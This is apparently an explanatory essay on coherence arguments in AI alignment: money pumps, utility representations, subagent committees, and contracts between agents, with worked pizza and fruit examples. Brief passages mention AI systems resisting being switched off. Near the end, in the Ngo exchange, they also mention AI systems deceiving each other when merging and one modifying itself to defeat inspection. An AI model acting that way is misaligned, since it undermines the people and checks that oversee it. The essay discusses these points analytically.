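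Omohundro's own example is a person who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. If each taxi ride costs $60, this person pays $180 for every round trip and never wants to stay put. A system that could edit its preferences would only have to reverse one of the three to stop wasting money, though the argument doesn't determine which one.

Researchers cared about the conclusion because a system that pursues a goal very competently could be dangerous if its goal differs from ours. If the argument works, we can predict something important about advanced AI systems before anyone builds them.

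### Apples, oranges and a liver

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) gave the argument its best-known form. It begins with a money pump for pizza toppings, then goes further with a fruit example that leads to quantities as well as a ranking. In this example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges | What an orange must be worth to her |
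|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | At least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | At most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | At most 3 apples |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. No single exchange rate fits all her trades. Her strategy is dominated because, by her own preferences, she would have done better not trading. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, either a person's trades fit some fixed set of exchange rates or the person could have ended up with more fruit. Fixed rates can be expressed in a common unit, called utility.

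He makes the same point about Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant when he could still buy ten such machines, he gives up 30 lives to save one. If he leaves no improvement of this kind undone, we can describe his spending by a fixed price per life. He might, for instance, accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more. He doesn't need to have that number in mind, and he may think it wrong to put a price on a life. (The description is only approximate when the options are large, because he may not have enough money left for a good one.)

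To introduce chance, suppose an apple is worth 1 to Alice, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to swap her apple for an orange if a coin lands heads or three plums if it lands tails. She would get something worth 2 or 1.5, so she should accept however likely heads is. When some of the possible results are worse than the apple, she needs to weight them, and Yudkowsky argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must use weights that behave like probabilities. He cites a large family of "coherence theorems" that support such conclusions. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that any theorem proves what the argument needs, mainly because of the completeness axiom.

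Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence is usually too hard to compute. But if a machine far more intelligent than we are goes in circles because the problem is too hard for it, we probably won't notice the circles either, so the machine will look coherent to us. This claim is weaker than Omohundro's because it concerns only how the machine appears. It also assumes that the machine is better than we are at spotting this kind of mistake, which doesn't follow from its being better at, say, mathematics.

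### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that the conclusion is empty. Take an agent's policy, meaning a complete specification of what it does after every possible history of the world. For any policy whatsoever, we can define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

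The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy scores more. It therefore maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does.

Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches left (L) or right (R) once a second. In three seconds it twitches L, R, R. We give it one point for each twitch that matches this sequence.

| Sequence | Utility |
|---|---|
| LRR (what the robot does) | 3 |
| LLR, LRL, RRR | 2 |
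| LLL, RLR, RRL | 1 |
| RLL | 0 |

The robot's sequence scores highest of the eight because we chose the utility function to fit it. If the robot had done RLL, we would have given RLL the 3 points. Knowing that the robot maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict its next twitch, or whether it will gather resources or resist being switched off. A robot that was trying to collect these points might guard its battery so that it could keep twitching, but this one may only have a random number generator connected to its motors.

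Even an agent that falls victim to a money pump can be interpreted as having coherent preferences that change over time. Bales considers an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second and an apple to a carrot at the third. Its preferences then contain no cycle, as in Davidson and his colleagues' reply about changing tastes. Without some limit on its use, this reply would defend any agent against the charge of incoherence.

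An agent that pays to end up where it started sometimes has a good reason. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) imagines someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This isn't a money pump, because the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Shah argued only against the idea that we can infer goals from intelligence alone. He treated separately the question of whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He hoped that someone might build a capable system that fits the mathematics of expected utility but lacks the dangerous features people associate with it.

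### What the preferences are about

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it was never meant for preferences over whole histories. Robert wastes money only because we assume that he wants to save lives. Alice makes a mistake only if she wants fruit, not if she enjoys trading for its own sake. Once we fix what an agent's preferences are about, some behaviour no longer fits any sensible utility function.

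*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a related reply, accepts that every object perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the effects it actually has and 0 to any others. Describing a stone this way doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. But the reply argues that if it is useful for you to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you.

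John Wentworth and David Lorell treated the subject mathematically in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It appears near the top of *Coherence Arguments*, a reading list on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate. An example with three rooms can show how a theorem of this kind works in a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one possible result.

Suppose a robot can move between any two of the rooms A, B and C in one minute, or stay where it is. Its policy specifies what it does in each room at each time. We assume its utility depends only on the room it ends in.

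Suppose a robot can move between three rooms, A, B and C, and its utility depends only on the room it ends in. If the robot always stays where it starts, then it stays in A even though it could have gone to B or C. For this to be optimal under a utility function u, u(A) must be at least as high as u(B) and u(C). The same reasoning applies when it starts in B or C, so all three rooms must have equal utility. A robot that always ends in B, by contrast, maximises a function that gives B the highest utility. So when utility depends only on the final room, some behaviour maximises only a trivial utility function, which gives every outcome the same value.

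The same method works for longer periods and for rooms that aren't all connected. We start with the values of the final states, V(s, T) = u(s), and work backwards:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that the robot can reach from s

A policy is optimal if each move leads to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose an optimal policy sends the robot to X at time t when it could have gone to Y, and in another situation sends it to Y at time t when it could have gone to X. Then X and Y must have the same value at that time. If enough of these ties connect the final states, the policy is optimal only for the trivial utility function, which values all final states equally.

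How much this rules out depends on what else we assume. In the last minute, the robot can go from each of three rooms to any of the three, so there are 3³ = 27 possible policies for that minute. Only six are ruled out, those that take the robot from the three rooms to three different rooms. Under each of the other 21, there is at least one room where the robot never ends up, so we can say that it likes that room less. If we also assume that it isn't indifferent between any two rooms, only three policies remain: always end in A, always end in B and always end in C. Its earlier moves don't matter, so a robot that wanders about for an hour and goes to B in the last minute does as well as one that goes straight to B and waits.

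We can criticise the hour of wandering only if we include something like fuel in the final state and assume that the robot wants some left. The example also involves no chance, so it yields neither probabilities nor expected utilities. To apply it, we need to know what the robot would do from every room, including rooms it never enters. It also assumes that the robot cares about where it ends up, an assumption that Shah said intelligence alone doesn't justify.

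Richard Ngo sided with Shah in a 2019 post, *Coherent Behaviour in the Real World is an Incoherent Concept*. One difficulty is that real systems never face exactly the same choice twice. If we describe options as snapshots of the world, we leave out things that an agent may reasonably care about, such as whether it kept a promise. If we describe them as complete histories, any behaviour counts as coherent, including the twitching robot's. A useful description has to lie somewhere in between, and the theorems don't determine where.

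Wei Dai's post of the same year, *Three Ways That 'Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent' Can Be False*, raised a different doubt. Bales cites it when noting that developers optimise a system in a training environment, so we might expect it to approximate an expected-utility maximiser only in similar environments. A system trained to buy groceries might trade apples for oranges at consistent rates but trade shares in a cycle, ending up with the ones it started with.

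### A pressure instead of a proof

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way at all, but she thinks this matters less than it seems to, because coherence might still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She also points out that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does. Suppose an assistant program signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of actions. But if it actually wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and has weighed the two differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change. If it can notice and correct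 the problem, its behaviour will change.

It isn't obvious that a program has preferences apart from its behaviour, so Grace gives an example with people. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the matter eventually and drive off. They want to resolve their conflict because they are missing an outing. They are a unanimity committee, so the pressure on them doesn't come from a money pump.

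Grace guesses that a system that became more coherent would be much like it was before, but less conflicted. If it had valued a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, it would more likely settle on 12 than develop an unrelated desire. It would also waste less effort. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans makes less progress than it would under any one of them. So she expects systems to generally pursue their goals more effectively as they become more coherent, which she thinks adds at least a little to the risk.

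Shah's objection still applies, but more narrowly, because this argument starts with a system that already cares about things like money or balls. Grace herself says that if a system has nothing like preferences, coherence arguments don't obviously apply to it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. No one knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, either. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people are still incoherent in some well-known choices between gambles.

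Some inconsistencies also lie between a system and its owner. Suppose an AI system values red balls more on Tuesdays. It isn't incoherent, since a red ball on Tuesday is a different option from a red ball on another day, and it has no reason of its own to change. But if you turn down a red ball for $13 and your system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you have done worse than you could have. The loss is spread over two parties, like that of Christensen and his wife, and it gives you a reason to change the system.

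### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

Bales examines the argument as a prediction about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military work at roughly the human level. He divides the argument into three premises: that a money pump exists for each axiom, that such systems won't be exploitable, and that it is useful to know that they will act as expected-utility maximisers. He rejects all three. On the third, he agrees with Shah that knowing a system will act as an expected-utility maximiser tells us nothing unless we already know something about its utility function.

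The premise about money pumps fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept even the smallest risk of C for a chance to get A instead of B. If it still prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether 10% or one in a billion. This is odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because each penny removes a risk of C.

An advanced system might well have such preferences. If it were designed to promote wellbeing, it might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people and pay to avoid even the smallest chance of it. A swindler could promise it infinite value for £100. But the system would have to assess whether the swindler was lying and whether another use of the £100 offered a better chance of infinite value, so it would probably refuse.

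An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without satisfying all the axioms. Bales notes that mathematicians have modelled agents that violate continuity, and even some that violate completeness as well. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, though he leaves the question open. Models with fewer axioms may be too permissive to predict much. He also considers keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as people remember that it is one.

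Bales doubts that advanced systems would benefit overall from becoming completely immune to exploitation. The effort of making a system's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about the stock market, for example. Consistency also takes computation. A system that describes the world by 40 yes-or-no questions already has more than a trillion possible states to consider. It can use a coarser description or an approximation, but then it may miss something or be only roughly coherent.

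Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them in various ways. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options form 45 pairs to rank, and 1,000 options form 499,500. Bales doesn't regard this as decisive, only as a reason to doubt that more capable systems will automatically be more coherent.

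He concludes that attempts to make AI more capable will push it towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk, though the approximation needn't be close.

### Where the pressure would come from

An adversary can correct only the inconsistencies that he knows about and can profit from. Bales points out that if a system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, nobody can exploit them without access to the mineral. An adversary with a copy of the system's code might find more of these weaknesses, but he may also have easier methods. People usually take advantage of each other through lies, threats or better information, and even a perfectly coherent agent is vulnerable to all of these. Circular preferences can also harm an agent without an adversary, as they do Omohundro's taxi passenger, but this puts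 pressure only on the cycles that the agent is likely to run into.

More broadly, a firm that keeps wasting money in a market eventually has less to spend. Yet Bales observes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle that traps Ana, Ben and Cleo. Democracies can also cycle as one government replaces another. Either these cycles do little harm, or majority voting has advantages that make up for it.

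Competition removes groups that lose money, so it favours any rule that prevents the losses, such as a rule against reopening decisions. It doesn't particularly favour a single consistent ranking.

Training could work more directly. Developers who score a system on its results will tend to weed out behaviour that wastes resources in the tasks they set. They can also reward consistency itself, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes. One test it suggests uses the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that purchases within a budget are consistent with maximising utility if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, this axiom forbids purchases that show a circle of preferences.

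Suppose a shopping agent buys fruit on two days.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |

On the first day, the agent chose one basket although the other was cheaper, which suggests that it prefers the basket it chose. On the second day, it chose the other basket, although the first was now cheaper. If it had bought the baskets in the opposite order, it would have had the same six apples and six oranges for $16 instead of $20. A developer could penalise choices like these without deciding how many apples the agent should want.

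But this kind of training improves only consistency. As *Revealed Rationality* acknowledges, a model could have well-defined probabilities and utilities that are both terrible, so developers still need other training signals. Consistency training may also leave the agent inconsistent about choices unlike those in training. If developers train the members of a group one at a time, each member may become consistent while the group's majority preferences still form a cycle. To correct this, developers would have to score what the group does together.

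Correcting itself may not be in the system's interest, although Omohundro expected the system to do so. Bales considers a system with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A that is designing its successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to change at least one of these three. Suppose it makes the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying for a worse outcome. A similar problem arises if it reverses either of the other preferences instead. The repair is worthwhile only if the system expects to lose more to sellers without it than it would lose through its successor's choices.

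Instead of making its preferences coherent, a system that can rewrite them can presumably make itself resolute, so that it keeps to a plan of refusing the seller's offers. A system's ability to rewrite its own code is therefore a better reason to expect it to avoid sure losses than to expect it to become coherent.

If Ana, Ben and Cleo were programs that could edit themselves, they would have to change their committee's rules, because none of them would find a faulty preference to repair.

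## Committees and markets as models of an agent (2019–2025)

No seller can money-pump a committee that requires unanimity, even though it has no utility function. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth used such committees to describe single agents. He had started by wondering what utility function the world's financial markets maximise, and concluded that a committee describes them better than a single utility maximiser does. This conflicts with a loose reading of the coherence arguments, which suggests that markets should behave like one utility maximiser because traders compete for every easy profit, making markets very hard to exploit.

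### A committee in a pizza order

Suppose an agent likes pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth if swapping were free.

Wentworth draws these preferences as a graph. Arrows lead from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers one pizza to another if a path of arrows leads from the second to the first. No path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni, and no path forms a loop.

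We can number the pizzas so that every arrow leads to a higher number, for example cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. But we could also give mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2. Either numbering wrongly implies that the agent would make one of the two swaps it always refuses. Two numbers for each pizza avoid the problem:

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
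| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each column is the utility function of an imaginary committee member, who vetoes any change that lowers their utility. The committee then makes exactly the same swaps as the agent.

The same construction works for any finite set of options. If the agent doesn't rank two options, x and y, then no path connects them, so we can add an arrow from x to y without creating a circle. We can then number the options so that all the arrows lead upwards, which gives us a member who prefers y to x. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives us a member who prefers x to y. If we do this for every unranked pair, the committee deadlocks wherever the agent has no preference. It agrees wherever the agent has one, because every member's numbering follows the original arrows.

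A much smaller committee is usually enough. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that works the order dimension of the graph. It is 2 for the pizzas above. With three toppings, say ham, olives and mushrooms, there are eight possible pizzas and the order dimension is 3. To see why two members aren't enough, note that the agent doesn't rank ham alone against olives with mushrooms, so some member has to prefer the ham. Likewise, some member has to prefer olives alone to ham with mushrooms. One member can't have both preferences. Everyone on the committee likes extra toppings, so that member would prefer ham to olives with mushrooms, olives with mushrooms to olives, olives to ham with mushrooms, and ham with mushrooms to ham, which is a cycle. The same is true of any other two toppings, so each topping needs its own member. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas, and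 ten members are enough.

Wentworth says that a committee can represent any consistent preferences, meaning any without cycles. This is true only because he counts every path of arrows as a preference, which makes the preferences transitive as well as acyclic. The group of four described earlier changes position when three members agree. It may have three votes for A over B and three for B over C, but only two for A over C. It would then move from C to B and from B to A, but not directly from C to A. Nobody can exploit the group when there are only three options, yet no unanimity committee behaves like this, because if no member objects to either step, no member objects to the two combined.

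The representation also doesn't show that an agent has parts. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of many negotiating subagents. He may be right, but the mathematics fits an undivided agent with the same incomplete preferences equally well.

### The wealth behind the prices

Some agents' choices depend on how they reached their present position. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences contradict each other if the states are only cities, but not if "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" are different states. The traveller can't move directly between these two states and has no preference between them, so the preferences are incomplete in a way that a committee can represent.

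In a market, the hidden part of the state is how much each trader owns. Suppose Nora always spends three quarters of her wealth on bread and the rest on wine, while Omar does the reverse. Together they have 500 loaves and 500 bottles, and they trade until neither wants to trade any more.

| Who has 80% of the wealth | Share of wealth spent on bread | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 65% | 1.86 bottles |
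| Omar | 35% | 0.54 bottles |

If an outsider offers Nora and Omar a loaf of bread for a bottle of wine, they accept when Nora is rich and refuse when Omar is. The total amounts of bread and wine are the same in both cases, so no utility function of those totals can describe the market's choices. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility maximiser whose choices would match those of the whole market.

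The economist William Gorman worked out in 1953 when the distribution of wealth doesn't matter. At any given prices, everyone has to spend an extra dollar in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. Person i's purchases of each good must then have the form

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × mᵢ

where p stands for the prices and mᵢ for the person's wealth. The first term can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for all. When we add up everyone's purchases, only total wealth matters. Nora and Omar fail this condition, since she spends 75 cents of an extra dollar on bread and he spends 25.

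In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied a market's excess demand, which is what traders want to hold at given prices minus what they already have. They showed that even if every trader is a well-behaved utility maximiser, the total has to meet only a few weak conditions. It must vary continuously with prices and stay the same if all prices double, and what traders want to buy must be worth as much as what they want to sell. With at least as many traders as goods, and leaving aside prices near zero, any pattern that meets these conditions could come from some market. Many of these patterns couldn't come from a single utility maximiser, so a market need not have a representative agent, though a particular market may have one.

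An outsider may still be able to exploit a market like this. Suppose Nora is rich and an outsider sells the pair a loaf for 1.5 bottles. Nora and Omar then bet heavily on an election, and Omar ends up with 80% of the wealth. The outsider then sells them a bottle for 1.5 loaves. Both times the outsider's price was better than their own, but together they have lost half a loaf and half a bottle. Wentworth could reply that this isn't a money pump, because Omar is now rich and so the market hasn't returned to its earlier state. Neither Nora nor Omar regrets trading with the outsider. But if wealth keeps shifting back and forth between them, the outsider can keep draining their joint stock. *Why Subagents?* doesn't rule this out, since its argument leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth calls extending it to uncertain outcomes a wide-open problem.

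Adding hidden states too freely can make the model uninformative. If the state includes the agent's entire history, any behaviour counts as consistent, even that of Shah's twitching robot. The model is informative about markets because we can measure wealth separately from the market's choices.

### Money left on the table

Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, objected that the market only seems to lack a utility function because we add up the bread and wine without considering who gets them. A market can reasonably treat "Nora gains a loaf" and "Omar gains a loaf" as different outcomes.

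Wentworth answered that even then, a market can pass up a certain gain. Suppose a stranger offers a deal in which Nora loses $1 and Omar gains $3, and Nora vetoes it. The stranger then offers one in which Nora gains $3 and Omar loses $1, and Omar vetoes that. If they had accepted both, each would be $2 richer. The market is efficient in the weak sense that nobody can money-pump it, but not in the stronger sense that it never passes up a certain gain.

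Soares accepted the distinction but denied that competent people would behave this way. Both of them want the $2, so they would find some way to get it, if necessary by paying each other without the stranger's knowledge. They don't need such payments if they can agree in advance. Suppose they know that they will get only one offer, which is equally likely to bring Nora $1,000,000 and cost Omar $1, or the other way round. If they agree to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain almost half a million dollars.

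Nora and Omar could also use an agreement to solve their earlier problem. Suppose they insure each other so that Nora always has 80% of their joint wealth. Then together they spend 65% of that wealth on bread at any prices, as if one person with a fixed utility function were buying it. The election no longer changes how they value bread, so the outsider has nothing to exploit.

Wentworth pointed out that Nora's and Omar's utility functions don't determine how they should divide a gain, because utilities have no common scale. Soares conceded this and said that the members need something more, such as a shared idea of what is fair. He also granted that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. For example, the organs of a body don't negotiate side deals over energy. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about which systems to study. Wentworth was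 interested in markets, bacteria and people as they are, and Soares in what very capable agents would do.

### Two vetoes and a contract

Wentworth came to accept Soares's point about contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee with gaps has a reason to close them. They illustrate the argument with the utility that each of them gets from five pizzas:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
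|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and receive three offers to swap it for another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

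We can't describe the pair's preferences with a utility function by giving unranked pizzas equal utility. Mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, but the pair prefers one of them to the other.

Before the offers start, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This gives them a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But the contract may be a bad deal for one of them. If people offer pepperoni much more often than anchovy, David will lose a lot of anchovy pizza and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide who gives up a veto, with the probabilities set so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract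 then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. If it shifts 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, David gains 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 and John gains 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

To see how large the effect is in their setup, suppose the pair starts with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four other pizzas. The table gives the chance of ending with each pizza, in 64ths, and each man's expected utility.

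| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John does, and David does with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

The last agreement leaves anchovy at 9 and moves 3 chances in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni. With these utilities, the simpler contract without a draw also makes both men better off. The advantage of the draw is that anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom gains from it, whatever their exact utilities.

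### Which preferences are stable?

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this example to any system with gaps in its preferences. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. In the example, the three options are pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. They claim that a system with strongly incomplete preferences can always improve its prospects with a contract of this kind, and that a system without them already acts as if it had a utility function. If both claims hold, the only preferences a system has no reason to change are those that fit a utility function.

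The claim about systems without such triples holds if their preferences are transitive. If the system can't rank x against y and can't rank y against z, then it can't rank x against z either, because the three would otherwise form a forbidden triple. So the options fall into groups whose members are unranked against each other. If s is better than t, which is in a different group, and s′ is in the same group as s, then the system has to rank s′ against t, since otherwise s, t and s′ would form a triple. It can't prefer t to s′, because s would then be better than s′ by transitivity. So s′ is better than t. By the same reasoning, everything in s's group is better than everything in t's group. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

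In the argument for the contract, John and David first give up both vetoes. If the third option then comes up less often than before, David keeps his veto with some probability, and if it comes up more often, John does. The probability can be set so that the third option is exactly as common as before, but the contract may also affect options outside the triple. Suppose people sometimes offer John and David a ham pizza, worth 3.5 to David and 2.5 to John. They would both accept it in place of mushroom or anchovy, but John would veto it in place of pepperoni. If a contract brings them pepperoni more often, they get ham less often, and David might lose overall. The original example avoids this because sausage replaces the three middle pizzas equally often. Wentworth and Lorell mention the problem and expect it to go away if the members value each pizza partly for what they can later trade it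 for.

David and John's incentive to sign also depends on which offers they will get. If nobody ever offers anchovy, the contract changes nothing and they have no reason to sign it. When there are many gaps, many contracts would help, some better for David and others better for John. Wentworth and Lorell don't show which one the two would choose. They say only that the members will close the gaps unless bargaining breaks down, which does happen in practice.

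Even if everything goes well, the pair ends up with only a ranking of pizzas, which falls short of expected-utility maximisation. If the pair also satisfies the axioms for lotteries and respects unanimity, then by Harsanyi's theorem it must maximise a weighted sum of the two men's utilities. The completed ranking fits any weight for David between 1/3 and 2/3, with the rest going to John. At exactly 2/3, pepperoni and anchovy tie, which matches how the pair behaves if David keeps his veto. The random draw therefore determines how much each man's wishes count from then on.

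### Foresight, news and disagreement

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. One is that the committee's members think about the future when they sign the contract but judge each later swap as if it were the last. This is odd if the members write the contract themselves, but it makes sense if something outside the committee, such as a designer, evolution or training, shapes their preferences in advance.

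If they do look ahead while trading, a pizza's value also depends on what they can trade it for. Suppose that many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza for mushroom. John and David should then want mushroom, but want it less as their time to trade runs out or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that fixes one ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date, so the contract would have to set a policy for what the members will do as circumstances change.

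John and David still need the contract even if they know which offers are coming. Suppose John knows they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. He would accept the anchovy if he could count on David to accept the pepperoni. But once they have anchovy, David will want to keep it, so John vetoes the first swap. A single agent with the same preferential gaps doesn't depend on anyone else to accept the second swap. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen argues that such an agent can avoid dominated strategies by planning ahead, without filling its gaps, though it may have other reasons to fill them.

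Differences in belief are another difficulty. If David expects many offers of pepperoni and John expects few, they may not find a probability that both consider fair. In the worked example, both gain whenever David gives up his veto with a probability above 5/12, so a small disagreement needn't stop them, but a large one might. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members could help, though they don't work out how.

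They end with a challenge to economists. If a real market has no representative agent, meaning that it doesn't behave like one utility maximiser, then its members are passing up gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts that would capture them. But those contracts may cost more to arrange than they would bring in. Part of that cost comes from private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This is because each side can gain by misstating its value.

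### Lying about pizza

Richard Ngo made this problem central in 2025. Calculating a weighted sum requires knowing how much each member wants each outcome, and in general the only way to find out is to ask them.

Suppose John and David have agreed to choose the pizza with the highest total utility. To prevent crude exaggeration, both use a scale on which cheese is 0 and sausage, which has sold out, is 1.

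| | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|
| David's true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| John's true utility | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| True total | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| What David reports | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Total with David's report | 0.75 | 1.20 |

If David tells the truth, they get pepperoni. If he claims that pepperoni is no better than cheese and that anchovy is almost as good as sausage, he gets his anchovy. John can exaggerate too, and then the "total" has little to do with what either of them wants.

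Ngo also doubted that the losers would keep such a bargain. He imagined two agents who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the smallest incentive could make it take everything from one and give it to the other. The two could toss a coin to decide whose utility will count, but whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to back out.

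John and David's contract also has this weakness. The draw has a one in three chance of letting David keep his veto. If it does, John expects 3.16, less than the 3.23 he would have had without a contract, so he would like to cancel the contract.

One reply was that the cake example is less troubling than it looks, because the two agents should welcome a gamble if they value cake in proportion to how much they get. Suppose their whole budget buys either 12 cakes for one agent or 10 for the other, and each agent is equally likely to be the one who can get 12. Splitting the budget evenly gives each agent 6 cakes or 5, for an average of 5.5. Spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives each agent 12 cakes half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 6. Ngo agreed that this works under ideal conditions, but he thought it would fail if the bargaining was even slightly less than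 ideal.

Another critic argued that two AI systems merging into one would want an arrangement that couldn't be improved for one without harming the other. Any such arrangement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A coin toss is needed only when two of these arrangements have the same weighted sum, as they do for John and David if David's weight is 2/3.

Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. Each partner makes some decisions alone, often without time to consult, so their actions won't always fit together perfectly. They could avoid this by putting one partner in charge, who would promise to take the other's wishes into account. But the other would have to trust that promise, and someone with all the power has little reason to keep it. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

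Machines might be able to solve the problem of trust in ways that married couples can't. One proposal was for two systems to build a successor together, each checking that it runs the program they agreed on, and then hand over all their resources and shut down. This would prevent the loser from backing out. Ngo answered that the proposal requires programs with an explicit utility function that one can read and combine, which a neural network doesn't have. The proposal also doesn't stop a system from changing itself before the merger. A system that falsely claims to become furious when it gets no cake could modify itself to make the claim true and then pass any inspection.

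Others suggested that very intelligent systems could work out each other's original goals from their training histories, or develop verifiable ways to reveal their inner workings to each other. Ngo doubted the first suggestion, because a system as clever as its inspector can be just as clever at deceiving it. No one in this exchange had evidence from actual systems.

### Coalitions in place of a weighted sum

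Ngo instead treats an agent as a coalition whose parts keep some power of their own. He first set this out in *Coalitional agency* (2024), which rests on three assumptions. The first is that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. The second is that the agent also wants to make its goals more systematic, and that this desire has to bargain with the goals themselves. The third is that outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't decide everything.

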